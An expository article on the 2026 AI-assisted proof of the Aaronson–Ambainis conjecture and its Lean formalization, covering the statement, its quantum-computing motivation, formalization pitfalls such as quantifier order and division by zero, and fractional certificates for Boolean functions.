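# The Lean formalization of the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

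## The conjecture and the Lean proof assistant

In November 2026 the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) published a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a statement about polynomials that limits how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones on random inputs. Alongside it, PSI published a formalization, meaning the theorem and its proof written in a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof assistant Lean checked it. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the announcement of 6 November, credits the discovery to an in-house research system running a non-public model from the AI company Anthropic. David Turturean, who developed and ran that system, wrote the mathematical paper, *A Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026).

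Turturean lists two formalized results, the main theorem and the conjecture in its original form, both about polynomials. The list does not include the link from polynomials to quantum computers, which rests on two older proofs that people checked by hand.

### The statement

We evaluate a polynomial $p$ in $n$ variables only on strings of $n$ bits. Since $x_i^2 = x_i$ when $x_i$ is 0 or 1, we can remove repeated factors from each term. The degree $d$ of $p$ is then the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term. The polynomial is bounded if its values on all $2^n$ strings lie in a fixed interval, here $[0,1]$.

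Two averages over a uniformly random string $X$ enter the conjecture. The variance measures how much $p$ varies overall:

$$\mathrm{Var}[p] = \mathbb{E}\big[(p(X) - \mathbb{E}[p])^2\big].$$

The influence of the $i$th variable measures how much $p$ changes when that one bit flips. With $X^i$ for the string $X$ with its $i$th bit flipped,

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i[p] = \mathbb{E}\big[(p(X) - p(X^i))^2\big].$$

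The conjecture is that every bounded polynomial of low degree has an influential variable. If $p$ has degree $d$, values in $[0,1]$ and variance at least $\varepsilon > 0$, then for some $i$

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i[p] \ge (\varepsilon/d)^{O(1)}.$$

The $O(1)$ stands for an exponent that is the same for all polynomials. Turturean proves the conjecture with exponent 7. The conjecture is difficult because the number of variables $n$ does not appear on the right-hand side.

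As an example, Physical Superintelligence uses the polynomial $f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$, which has degree 2. Flipping bit 4 always changes the value by 0.5, so bit 4 has influence 0.25. Flipping bit 3 always changes it by 0.1, so bit 3 has influence 0.01. Flipping bit 1 changes the value by 0.2, but only on the half of inputs where bit 2 is 1, so bit 1 has influence 0.02. Bit 2 has the same influence by symmetry. The variance of $f$ is 0.0725.

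The influences of any such polynomial add up to at least $4\varepsilon$, so at least one of them is at least $4\varepsilon/n$, where $n$ is the length of the string. This bound is good enough for four bits but useless for a billion. The conjecture replaces $n$ with a power of the degree, which can stay small however long the string gets.

Two standard examples show why the bound must depend on both $\varepsilon$ and $d$. The average of $n$ bits has degree 1, and each variable has influence only $1/n^2$. But its variance is $1/(4n)$, so the influence is a fixed multiple of the variance squared. The majority function, which is 1 when more than half of an odd number $n$ of bits are 1, has variance close to or equal to $1/4$ for every such $n$, but Turturean shows that its influences are at most $1/\sqrt{n}$. So a bound that depends only on the variance cannot hold, and majority is consistent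 with the conjecture only because its degree grows with $n$.

### Origin

In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson recalls that around 1999 he tried and failed to answer a question from Lance Fortnow and John Rogers about quantum computers and random inputs. Around 2008 he noticed that an answer would follow from a statement about influences. He presented this conjecture in a lecture at Banff that year, and he and Ambainis published it in *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups* (2009). Keller and Klein also date the conjecture to 2008 in *Quantum Speedups Need Structure* (2019), a proof attempt they later withdrew.

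The first version of the conjecture defined influence as the average absolute change in $p$. Artūrs Bačkurs then found an error in the derivation of the quantum consequences, and Aaronson and Ambainis repaired it by using the average squared change instead. They also proved that the two versions are equivalent up to the exponent. The 2026 proof uses both measures, bounding the absolute changes first and the squared changes last.

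### Why it matters for quantum computing

The setting is the query model, which counts only how often an algorithm reads its input. In *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, Swayne (2026) describes the input as a row of closed boxes, each holding a 0 or a 1. A classical query opens one box, while a quantum query can act on many boxes in superposition but doesn't reveal all their contents.

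For some problems, quantum algorithms need exponentially fewer queries than classical algorithms. The core of Peter Shor's factoring algorithm finds the period of a long sequence, and it relies on a promise that the sequence repeats, which hardly any sequence does. Other problems come with no promise, so the algorithm must give the right yes-or-no answer on every possible input. For these problems, *Quantum Lower Bounds by Polynomials*, by Beals, Buhrman and colleagues, showed in the 1990s that the quantum advantage is at most polynomial, because a classical algorithm can solve any problem that takes $T$ quantum queries with $O(T^6)$ queries. The many cases between these extremes remained open, in particular what a quantum algorithm can do on a typical random input.

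Polynomials come in through another result from the same paper. A quantum state is a list of numbers, called amplitudes, one for each basic configuration of the machine. Before the first query, none of them depends on the input, so as polynomials in the input bits they have degree 0. A query to position $i$ flips a designated bit of the machine exactly when $x_i = 1$. If the amplitudes for that bit being 0 and 1 were $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the new amplitude for 0 is

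$$(1 - x_i)\,\alpha + x_i\,\beta,$$

which raises the degree by at most one. Between queries the machine only forms fixed linear combinations of amplitudes, and these leave the degree alone. After $T$ queries every amplitude has degree at most $T$. The probability of answering yes is a sum of squared magnitudes of amplitudes, so it is a polynomial of degree at most $2T$. It is also a probability, and therefore lies in $[0,1]$ on every input. This is exactly the kind of polynomial that the conjecture covers.

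Aaronson and Ambainis turned this into a classical imitation of the quantum algorithm. The aim is to estimate the quantum algorithm's probability of saying yes to within an error $\eta$, on all but a fraction $\delta$ of inputs:

1. Write down the polynomial $p$ for that probability.
2. If the variance of $p$ is at most $\eta^2\delta/2$, output its mean and stop. By Chebyshev's inequality the mean is then within $\eta$ of the true value except with probability at most $\delta/2$.
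3. Otherwise find a variable with large influence, read that bit, substitute its value into $p$ and go back to step 2.

Substituting a bit keeps the polynomial bounded and never raises its degree, so the conjecture applies again in each round. The procedure must also stop after few reads. The influences of a bounded polynomial add up to at most its degree, here $2T$, and reading a variable of influence $w$ lowers the expected total by $w$. If every variable read has influence at least $w$, the expected number of reads is therefore at most $2T/w$. The conjecture makes $w$ polynomial in $\eta$, $\delta$ and $1/T$, so this bound is polynomial too, whereas an exponentially small $w$ would make it exponential in $T$.

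With his exponent, Turturean gets at most $(4T)^8\eta^{-14}\delta^{-8}$ classical queries. This bound describes how the number of queries grows, but it doesn't give a practical way to simulate a quantum algorithm. Even for a single quantum query with $\eta = \delta = 0.1$, it exceeds $10^{26}$ classical queries, far more than the length of any real input.

The qualifier "most inputs" matters because Aaronson and Ambainis give an example in which almost every string satisfies the promise and the quantum advantage is still exponential. The task is to tell strings with a certain hidden symmetry (valid inputs to a problem of Daniel Simon's) from strings that differ from every such string in at least a tenth of their positions. For strings of length $N$, a quantum algorithm needs $O(\log N)$ queries, and a classical one that must be right on every allowed input needs roughly $\sqrt{N}$. But symmetric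 strings are so rare that a classical algorithm can always answer "no symmetry" without reading the input and be right almost every time. The conjecture implies that something similar happens whenever the promise holds for a constant fraction of all strings.

The conjecture also bears on the Fortnow–Rogers question. An oracle is a black box that a program may consult, and one way to compare two kinds of computer is to give both the same random oracle. Aaronson and Ambainis showed that, if their conjecture is true, anyone who used a random oracle to separate efficient quantum computation from classical computation that succeeds on most instances would also have to prove $P \neq P^{\#P}$, a separation of ordinary complexity classes without the random oracle. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, an exposition of the new proof, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) point to their own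 stronger version, in which the random-oracle separation would require proving that quantum computers outperform classical randomized ones on promise problems without any oracle.

### What the result leaves untouched

The theorem does not affect Shor's algorithm, because the algorithm's input is periodic and therefore far from random. Aaronson (2026) makes this point in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* and adds that simulating physics and chemistry on a quantum computer generally doesn't involve oracles. In his view, the theorem rules out a class of speedups that most researchers never believed in.

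The restriction to yes-or-no questions is essential because the corresponding statement is false for search problems, where the algorithm has to produce an object with some property. Blanc and colleagues cite a search problem from Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry that a quantum algorithm solves with polynomially many queries to a random oracle, while every classical algorithm needs exponentially many.

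The query model counts how many bits an algorithm reads, not how long it runs. The classical imitation above reads few bits, but working out which bit to read next may take enormous computation. Factoring illustrates the difference. As Beals and colleagues note, both classical and quantum computers need about $N$ queries to read an $N$-bit number. The known quantum advantage is entirely in the computation that follows.

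### What was known before

For general bounded polynomials, every earlier bound was exponential in the degree. Aaronson and Ambainis observed that a theorem of Dinur, Friedgut, Kindler and O'Donnell from before the conjecture gives a variable of influence at least $\varepsilon^3/2^{O(d)}$. For quantum computing, this implies that $2^{O(T)}$ classical queries suffice on most inputs, regardless of input length. Later authors found new proofs of exponential bounds.

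Polynomial bounds were already known for Boolean functions, which take only the values 0 and 1. O'Donnell, Saks, Schramm and Servedio proved in 2005 that a Boolean function $f$ with $\Pr[f=1]\Pr[f=0] \ge \varepsilon$ has a variable of influence at least $4\varepsilon/D$, where $D$ is the number of queries a deterministic classical algorithm needs in the worst case. Nisan and Szegedy had earlier bounded $D$ by a polynomial in the degree of $f$. Together these results settle the conjecture for Boolean functions, but not for quantum algorithms, whose acceptance probability can be 0.5 on one input and 0.37 on the next, and need not be close to any Boolean function.

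The conjecture had also been proved for special classes of polynomials. Turturean's survey includes Montanaro's proof for certain polynomials whose coefficients all have the same absolute value, and a proof by Bansal, Sinha and de Wolf for a family of forms that satisfy a stronger boundedness condition. In August 2026 Blanc, Docter, Strassle and Tan worked directly on the quantum statement and proved it for algorithms that make their queries in a fixed number of parallel rounds. Their bound has the number of rounds in the exponent, so it is weak for an algorithm that chooses each query based on the result of the previous one.

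### Lean

Lean dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Users write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and the program checks that each proof establishes its theorem. Lean's logic is a form of dependent type theory, which its official textbook describes as powerful enough to prove almost any conventional mathematical theorem.

In type theory, every expression, or term, has a type. For example, the term `3` has the type of natural numbers. A proposition is also a type, and its proofs are the terms of that type, so proving a proposition means writing down a term of that type. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair of proofs, and a proof of "if P then Q" is a function that takes any proof of P and returns a proof of Q. A proof that an object with some property exists is a pair made of the object and a proof that it has the property.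 A proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is therefore a function that takes a polynomial, along with proofs that it is bounded, has degree at most $d$ and has variance at least $\varepsilon$, and returns a variable and a proof that this variable's influence is large enough.

Hardly anyone writes long proofs as terms by hand. Users write tactics, which are commands that build the term piece by piece. The textbook chapter *Using Lean as a Proof Assistant* starts with about the smallest example there is:

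```lean
variable (P : Prop)

theorem easy : P → P := by
  intro h
  apply h
```

The first line introduces `P` as an arbitrary proposition; `Prop` is the type of all propositions. The next line names the theorem `easy` and states, after the colon, that P implies P. The word `by` opens a tactic proof, and Lean displays one goal, `P → P`. The tactic `intro h` assumes the left-hand side, gives the assumed proof of P the name `h`, and leaves `P` as the goal. Since `h` is a proof of P, `apply h` completes the proof.

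The two tactics have built the term `fun h => h`, the function that returns its input. Lean passes this term to its kernel, the small part of the program that checks finished proofs against the rules of the logic. The kernel computes the term's type, `P → P`, and accepts the proof because this type matches the statement. If the theorem had been `P → Q` for some unrelated Q, and a faulty tactic had produced the same term, the kernel would still compute the type `P → P` and would reject the proof because the types don't match.

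So the tactics can be large, clever and even buggy without causing Lean to accept a false theorem. According to the Lean reference manual, a bug in a tactic can at worst produce a confusing error message. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI model wrote the tactics, which is a large part of Lean's appeal for a proof like PSI's. Readers then have to trust only the kernel and the wording of the theorem. To help catch bugs in the kernel, several people have written independent kernels in other programming languages; if two kernels give different results for the same proof, one of them has a bug (slides from the Lean developers, 2026).

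A proof about averages over bit strings needs real numbers, finite sums and polynomials. Building these from bare logic would be a large project, so Lean users import them from Mathlib, the community library of definitions and proved theorems. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* lists more than 107,000 definitions and 220,000 theorems. The library ranges from basic algebra to modern research mathematics, and de Moura, Lean's creator, estimates in his slides *Lean* that it needs fewer than 1,000 more definitions to cover modern research. Even when Mathlib has a definition, it may lack a theorem about it that a new proof needs, and whoever formalizes the proof must then prove that theorem too.

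## The theorem as it is stated for the computer

The two formalized results are Theorem 1.1 and Corollary 1.2 of Turturean's paper. Theorem 1.1 is the main theorem, stated in the form that suits the proof. Corollary 1.2 states the conjecture on the scale that Aaronson and Ambainis chose, with a specific number for the exponent they left unspecified.

### The two statements

In Theorem 1.1 each bit is $-1$ or $1$ instead of 0 or 1, and the function's values lie in $[-1,1]$. Flipping bit $j$ of a string $x$ then means changing the sign of $x_j$, which gives the string $x^j$. The influence has a factor of one half inside the square:

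$$\mathrm{Inf}_j(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{f(x) - f(x^j)}{2}\right)^2\right].$$

The degree of a function of signs is defined by its Fourier coefficients. For a set $T$ of positions, let $\chi_T(x)$ be the product of the signs $x_i$ with $i$ in $T$. Every real function on $\{-1,1\}^n$ can be written in exactly one way as a sum $\sum_T \hat f(T)\chi_T$, and the numbers $\hat f(T)$ are its Fourier coefficients. The function has degree at most $d$ if $\hat f(T) = 0$ for every set $T$ with more than $d$ elements.

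Now take whole numbers $n$ and $d$, both at least 1, and suppose that $f$ assigns each string in $\{-1,1\}^n$ a value between $-1$ and 1 and has degree at most $d$. According to Theorem 1.1, some coordinate $j$ then satisfies

$$\mathrm{Inf}_j(f) \ge \frac{\sqrt{15}}{500\,\pi^4}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)^{5/2}}{d^6}.$$

The constant factor in the bound is about $7.95 \cdot 10^{-5}$. When Aaronson describes the result as an influence of roughly $1/d^6$, he means this bound for functions whose variance stays constant.

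Corollary 1.2 goes back to bits 0 and 1 and to the influence without the one half. Let $d \ge 0$ be an integer, and let $p\colon \mathbb{R}^n \to \mathbb{R}$ be a polynomial of degree at most $d$ with $0 \le p(X) \le 1$ for all $X$ in $\{0,1\}^n$ and $\mathrm{Var}[p] > 0$. Then $n \ge 1$, $d \ge 1$, and there is an $i$ with

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i[p] \ge c_0\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}[p]^{5/2}}{d^6} \ge \left(\frac{\mathrm{Var}[p]}{d}\right)^7, \qquad\text{where } c_0 = \frac{8\sqrt{15}}{125\,\pi^4}.$$

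If $\mathrm{Var}[p] \ge \varepsilon > 0$, both inequalities also hold with $\varepsilon$ in place of the variance.

### Changing the scale

The corollary follows from the theorem by substitution. Let $X_i = (1-x_i)/2$, which turns the sign $1$ into the bit 0 and the sign $-1$ into the bit 1, and let $f(x) = 2p(X) - 1$, which runs from $-1$ to $1$ as $p$ runs from 0 to 1.

Each difference $f(x) - f(x^i)$ is twice the corresponding difference of $p$. The one half in the definition of influence cancels the two, so $\mathrm{Inf}_i(f) = \mathrm{Inf}_i[p]$. The variance has no such factor and grows by $2^2 = 4$. Since $4^{5/2} = 32$, rewriting the bound of Theorem 1.1 in terms of $\mathrm{Var}[p]$ multiplies its constant by 32, which gives the constant of Corollary 1.2:

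$$c_0 = 32\cdot\frac{\sqrt{15}}{500\,\pi^4} = \frac{8\sqrt{15}}{125\,\pi^4} \approx 2.54\cdot 10^{-3}.$$

The substitution doesn't raise the degree. It turns a product of $k$ different bits into a sum of products of at most $k$ signs, and repeated factors cancel in pairs because $x_i^2 = 1$.

### Why the exponent is 7

The right-hand side of the conjecture is a pure power of $\varepsilon/d$, with no constant in front. Turturean gets rid of the constant by raising the exponent, which works because $\mathrm{Var}[p]/d$ is never more than $1/4$. (If $p$ has values in $[0,1]$ and mean $\mu$, then $p^2 \le p$, so the variance is at most $\mu - \mu^2 \le 1/4$.)

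If $v$ is the variance and $t = v/d$, then $v^{5/2}/d^6 = t^6 v^{-7/2}$. Because $v$ is at most $1/4$, the factor $v^{-7/2}$ is at least $4^{7/2} = 128$, so $v^{5/2}/d^6$ is at least $128\,t^6$.

Multiplying by the constant $2.54 \cdot 10^{-3}$ gives about $0.326\,t^6$, which is at least $t^7$ because $t \le 1/4$. A proof can't rely on rounded decimals, so Turturean uses $\sqrt{15} > 7/2$ and $\pi^2 < 10$. These lower the coefficient from 0.326 to 0.287, which is still more than $1/4$.

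The exponent 6 doesn't follow from this constant, because the constant would have to be at least $v^{7/2}$ for every possible variance $v$. At $v = 1/4$, $v^{7/2}$ is $1/128$, or about 0.0078, which is roughly three times the constant. Exponents below 6 fail for large $d$, because $1/d^6$ shrinks faster than any lower power of $1/d$. So 7 is the smallest whole exponent that absorbs the constant.

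The smallest whole exponent is sensitive to the size of the constant. Turturean remarks that replacing one of his estimates with a sharper one by Agarwal and Ben-David would multiply the constant by 4, to about 0.0102. This is more than $1/128$, so the conjecture would hold with exponent 6. With a constant a quarter of the actual size, the smallest whole exponent would be 8. A misplaced factor of one half in the definition of influence would be enough to cause such a change.

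### From the conjecture to a formal statement

Aaronson and Ambainis wrote their bound as $(\varepsilon/d)^{O(1)}$. Complexity theorists know how to read this, but a formal statement must specify where the hidden exponent is quantified. The intended meaning is that there is a single constant $C$ such that, for all $n$, $d$, $\varepsilon$ and $p$, some variable has influence at least $(\varepsilon/d)^C$.

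If $C$ could be chosen after the polynomial, the statement would be almost trivial. Any polynomial with positive variance has a variable with positive influence, and $\varepsilon/d$ is at most $1/4$, so a large enough power of it is below that influence. The statement would still be easy to prove if $C$ depended only on the number of bits $n$, because the elementary bound of $4\varepsilon/n$ already gives $(\varepsilon/d)^C$ whenever $4^C \ge n$. A formal statement with its quantifiers in the wrong order could therefore have an easy proof that Lean would accept, but using the explicit exponent 7 rules this out.

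The original wording also omits the conditions that $\varepsilon$ is positive and $d$ is at least 1, which any human reader would supply. If a formal statement allowed $\varepsilon = -10$, every polynomial would satisfy the hypothesis, because variance is never negative. With $d = 1$ and exponent 7, the required influence would be negative, so the conclusion would be trivially true for any string with at least one bit. With an even exponent, such as the 22 in the first version from PSI's run, the required influence would be $10^{22}$ and the statement would be false.

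Later papers state these conditions differently. Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026), in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, restate the conjecture with $d \ge 1$ and $\varepsilon > 0$ explicitly. They prove a bound of $\Omega(\mathrm{Var}[p]^{12}/d^{12})$, and Blanc and colleagues prove $\Omega(\mathrm{Var}[p]^8/d^{12})$. The symbol $\Omega$ stands for an unnamed positive constant, so a formalizer would again have to settle the order of the quantifiers. Turturean's statements have no hidden constants and can go into Lean almost word for word.

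### What such a statement looks like in Lean

The following lines state the exponent-7 bound in Lean. They are an illustration, not an excerpt from PSI's repository, where the names and definitions may differ.

```lean
noncomputable def value {n : ℕ} (p : MvPolynomial (Fin n) ℝ)
    (X : Fin n → Bool) : ℝ :=
  MvPolynomial.eval (fun i => if X i then 1 else 0) p

noncomputable def mean {n : ℕ} (f : (Fin n → Bool) → ℝ) : ℝ :=
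  (∑ X, f X) / 2 ^ n

noncomputable def variance {n : ℕ} (f : (Fin n → Bool) → ℝ) : ℝ :=
  mean fun X => (f X - mean f) ^ 2

noncomputable def influence {n : ℕ} (f : (Fin n → Bool) → ℝ)
    (i : Fin n) : ℝ :=
  mean fun X => (f X - f (Function.update X i (!X i))) ^ 2

theorem influential_variable {n d : ℕ} (p : MvPolynomial (Fin n) ℝ)
    (hdeg : p.totalDegree ≤ d)
    (hbdd : ∀ X, 0 ≤ value p X ∧ value p X ≤ 1)
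    (hvar : 0 < variance (value p)) :
    ∃ i, (variance (value p) / d) ^ 7 ≤ influence (value p) i
```

`Fin n` is a type with exactly $n$ elements, used here as the positions in the string. A bit string is a function from positions to true or false, so `Fin n → Bool` is the type of all $2^n$ strings. `MvPolynomial (Fin n) ℝ` is Mathlib's type of polynomials with real coefficients and one variable per position, and `value` evaluates such a polynomial on a string, with 1 for true and 0 for false. In the definition of influence, `Function.update X i (!X i)` is the string `X` with bit `i` flipped. `noncomputable` means only that Lean need not produce a runnable program for calculations with real numbers.

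The three hypotheses are that the degree is at most $d$ (`hdeg`), the values lie in $[0,1]$ (`hbdd`), and the variance is positive (`hvar`). The conclusion comes after the last colon, where `∃ i` means "there is an $i$". A proof would follow `:= by`.

Most of the text is definitions, and an error in one would change the meaning of the theorem. For example, if `mean` divided by $n$ instead of $2^n$, Lean would still process the file, but the theorem would be about a different quantity. Auditors therefore read the definitions as well as the final statement.

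A formalizer could reasonably represent the strings in several ways. Each string could be a function into $\{-1,1\}$, which suits Theorem 1.1 because its Fourier expansion multiplies signs, or it could be the set of positions of its ones. The choice affects how awkward the proof is, but not whether the theorem is true.

The definition of degree affects the strength of the statement. Mathlib's `totalDegree` counts repeated factors, so the polynomial $X_1^{100}$ has degree 100. On bits it is the same function as $X_1$, whose degree by Fourier coefficients is 1. With exponent 7, the bound for $d = 100$ is $100^7 = 10^{14}$ times weaker than the bound for $d = 1$. Both versions of the theorem are true, and the one with Fourier coefficients implies the one with `totalDegree`.

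The exponent $5/2$ in Theorem 1.1 is more treacherous. If someone writes `v ^ (5/2)` for a real number `v`, Lean by default treats the exponent as a division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 2. The result would be a bound with $\mathrm{Var}(f)^2$, which is stronger because the variance is at most 1. Whether any bound of the form $c\,\mathrm{Var}(f)^2/d^\beta$ holds is one of the open questions at the end of Turturean's paper. The formalizer has to write `(5/2 : ℝ)` to get a real exponent, or avoid fractional powers altogether. Squaring Theorem 1.1 and clearing the denominators gives the equivalent inequality

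$$50000\,\pi^8\,d^{12}\,\mathrm{Inf}_j(f)^2 \ge 3\,\mathrm{Var}(f)^5,$$

which has neither roots nor division. Turturean states several of his intermediate theorems in such a form as well.

### Empty strings and division by zero

When $n = 0$, the only string is the empty one, and there are no coordinates. Theorem 1.1 includes functions of variance 0, and although its bound is trivial for them, its conclusion still requires a coordinate to exist. The theorem would be false for $n = 0$, so it assumes $n \ge 1$. Corollary 1.2 doesn't need this assumption because it requires positive variance, and a function on a single string has variance 0. Turturean therefore puts $n \ge 1$ and $d \ge 1$ in the corollary's conclusion.

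A function of degree 0 is constant, so with $d = 0$ the bound in Theorem 1.1 would contain $0/0$, which is meaningless on paper. In Lean, division of real numbers has to return a number for every pair of inputs, and by convention anything divided by 0 is 0. The theorem would therefore stay true in Lean without the assumption $d \ge 1$, but the extra case would be trivial, because the right-hand side would be 0 and no influence is negative.

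Turturean's rule for reciprocals is stricter than Lean's. He takes the reciprocal of a number only after proving that the number is positive, so his formulas mean the same thing on paper and in Lean. His other conventions match Mathlib's: an empty sum is 0, an empty product is 1, and a matrix with no rows and no columns has determinant 1. The last convention matters because the core of his proof uses a matrix with one row for each input on which a Boolean function is 1, and there may be no such inputs.

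One later step shows how a formal proof could go wrong without this care. At each input $x$, the proof gives the bits non-negative weights that limit how much $f$ can change when bits flip. To pass from $f$ to the Boolean function that is 1 where $f$ exceeds a level $t$, Turturean divides the weights by $|f(x) - t|$. When $f(x) = t$, this is a division by zero. A mathematician might treat the new weights as infinitely large, and the overview by Blanc and colleagues gives the quotient without a separate rule for such inputs. In Lean the new weights would all be zero, which would mean that no flip can change the Boolean function, and that is false in general. Turturean instead gives every bit weight 1 at these inputs.

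### The four-bit example

The polynomial from PSI's announcement, $f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$, makes the two scales easy to compare. Its values range from 0.1 to 0.9, so it satisfies the hypotheses of Corollary 1.2 with $d = 2$. The three non-constant terms share no bits, so their variances add up. A single random bit has variance $1/4$. The product $x_1x_2$ is 1 on a quarter of all inputs and has variance $3/16$. Hence

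$$\mathrm{Var}[f] = \frac{0.5^2}{4} + \frac{0.1^2}{4} + 0.2^2\cdot\frac{3}{16} = 0.0725.$$

The influences of bits 1 to 4 are 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.25. On the other scale, with signs $x_i$ in place of bits, the same polynomial becomes

$$g(x) = -0.1 - 0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2 - 0.1x_3 - 0.5x_4 + 0.1x_1x_2.$$

The numbers in front of the terms are the Fourier coefficients. The variance is the sum of their squares, leaving out the constant term, so it is $4 \cdot 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.29$, which is four times 0.0725. The influence of a bit is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that contain it. For bit 4 this is $0.5^2 = 0.25$, and for bit 1 it is $0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02$, as before.

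Either statement guarantees a bit with influence at least

$$\frac{8\sqrt{15}}{125\,\pi^4}\cdot\frac{0.0725^{5/2}}{2^6} \approx 5.6\cdot 10^{-8}.$$

The simpler form $(\mathrm{Var}[f]/d)^7$ gives only $8.2 \cdot 10^{-11}$. The influence of bit 4 is more than four million times the larger of these bounds.

Older bounds are stronger in such a small case. The elementary bound, four times the variance divided by $n$, gives $0.29/4 = 0.0725$. For polynomials with the same degree and variance, the new bound is larger only when the string has more than about five million bits. Turturean also quotes a bound by Defant, Mastyło and Pérez, which is $\mathrm{Var}(f)^2/(d^4e^{4d})$ on the scale of Theorem 1.1 and doesn't depend on $n$. For this polynomial it gives about $1.8 \cdot 10^{-6}$, some thirty times more than the new theorem. But it shrinks exponentially with the degree, and at this variance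 the new bound is larger from degree 4 onward.

### What the formalized statements leave out

According to PSI's announcement, the proof comes with "a complete formalization in Lean". This agrees with the paper for the theorem about polynomials, but the formalization doesn't cover the consequences for quantum computing. Those consequences follow from Corollary 1.2 through arguments in the 2014 journal version of Aaronson and Ambainis's paper.

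The bound of $(4T)^8\eta^{-14}\delta^{-8}$ classical queries is an example. Until the classical algorithm stops, the remaining polynomial has degree at most $2T$ and variance above $\eta^2\delta/2$, so Corollary 1.2 gives a variable of influence greater than

$$w = \left(\frac{\eta^2\delta}{4T}\right)^7.$$

The expected number of reads is at most $2T/w$. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches $2/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta/2$. So the algorithm stops within $4T/(\delta w) = (4T)^8\eta^{-14}\delta^{-8}$ reads on all but at most a fraction $\delta/2$ of inputs.

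Much of the size of this number comes from the round exponent 7. Using the sharper first inequality of Corollary 1.2 in the same argument gives a bound of about $5.7 \cdot 10^5\,T^7\eta^{-5}\delta^{-7/2}$. For one quantum query and $\eta = \delta = 0.1$, that is about $2 \cdot 10^{14}$ classical queries instead of more than $10^{26}$.

To check all this in Lean, someone would have to define quantum query algorithms, prove that their acceptance probabilities are polynomials of degree at most $2T$, and analyse the classical algorithm. None of this looks as hard as the theorem, but it would be a separate formalization.

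Aaronson and Ambainis derive further consequences in the same way. For example, if a quantum algorithm makes $Q$ queries and computes a Boolean function $f$ correctly on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, then a deterministic classical algorithm computes $f$ on all but a fraction $\varepsilon + \delta$ of inputs with $(Q/\delta)^{O(1)}$ queries. The statement about random oracles would be much harder to formalize, because it involves complexity classes and a random infinite oracle.

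Girish, Mittal, Nehoran and Raz showed that the conjecture for fair bits is equivalent to versions in which each bit is 1 with some other fixed probability, or in which the string has a fixed number of ones. Turturean also concludes that these versions are now theorems, but they depend on the proof of equivalence as well as on the formalized corollary.

Of the paper's results about functions on bit strings, Turturean lists only Theorem 1.1 and Corollary 1.2 as formalized. His proof of Theorem 1.1 doesn't use Theorem 1.5, an inequality that relates the influences of a Boolean function to the weights on its bits, so the proof can be checked without it. Blanc and colleagues make this inequality the central step of their exposition, and Huffstutler and colleagues use a special case. Both groups give their own proofs of what they use.

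## The inequality for Boolean functions

To find an influential bit of a real-valued function $f$, Turturean's proof first replaces $f$ by Boolean functions, one for each level $t$, with value 1 where $f$ exceeds $t$ and 0 elsewhere. Sections 3 to 5 of his paper are only about Boolean functions and do not use the degree. He proves there that some bit must be influential if weights on the bits, called fractional certificates, are small at enough inputs.

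### Fractional certificates

Let $g$ be a Boolean function on $\{-1,1\}^n$. An input $x$ is a 1-input if $g(x) = 1$ and a 0-input if $g(x) = 0$. An ordinary certificate at $x$ is a set of bits whose values at $x$ determine the value of $g$, whatever the other bits are. For example, a certificate for the majority function on 101 bits must contain at least 51 bits at the input whose bits are all 1.

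A fractional certificate at $x$ gives each bit $i$ a weight $\lambda_i \ge 0$ so that whenever flipping a set $S$ of bits changes the value of $g$, the weights of the bits in $S$ add up to at least 1. The size of the certificate is the sum of all its weights, $\|\lambda\|_1$. If every weight is 0 or 1, the bits of weight 1 form an ordinary certificate. Other weights can make the size much smaller. For example, at the all-ones input of the majority function on 101 bits, changing the value requires flipping at least 51 bits, so a weight of $1/51$ on each bit is enough. The size is then $101/51$, a little under 2, compared with 51 for an ordinary certificate.

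Avishay Tal introduced fractional certificates, and Justin Gilmer, Michael Saks and Srikanth Srinivasan did so independently. Aaronson had earlier defined randomized certificates, whose complexity equals that of fractional certificates up to a constant factor.

Every input has a fractional certificate, because a weight of 1 on every bit works. If $g$ is not constant, every certificate has total weight at least 1. The theorems below take one certificate $\lambda^x$ at each input $x$ as given, and the certificates at different inputs can be unrelated. A formal statement therefore represents the certificates as a function from inputs to lists of weights, with a hypothesis that covers every input and every set of bits.

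### The two-sided inequality

When a Boolean function changes, it changes by exactly 1. On the 0-to-1 scale, the influence of bit $j$ is thus the probability $I_j(g)$ that flipping bit $j$ of a random input changes the value. Theorem 1.5, which Turturean calls the two-sided inequality, is about two averages over all $2^n$ inputs. In the first, $\rho_1$, each 1-input counts with the reciprocal of its certificate's cost, and each 0-input counts as 0. In the second, $\rho_0$, the 0-inputs count with their reciprocal costs and the 1-inputs count as 0. For every non-constant $g$ and every choice of certificates,

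$$4\rho_1\rho_0 \le \max_j I_j(g).$$ If no certificate costs more than $K$, some bit has influence at least $4\Pr[g=1]\Pr[g=0]/K^2$.

Turturean's Example 2.5 is the function on two bits that is 1 only at $(1,1)$. At that input each single flip changes the value, so both weights must be at least 1 and the cheapest certificate costs 2. At $(-1,1)$ only flipping the first bit changes the value, and the weights $(1,0)$ cost 1. The weights $(0,1)$ do the same at $(1,-1)$. At $(-1,-1)$ the value changes only if both bits flip, and the weights $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ cost 1. The left-hand side is

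$$4\cdot\left(\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12\right)\cdot\left(\tfrac34\cdot 1\right) = \tfrac38.$$

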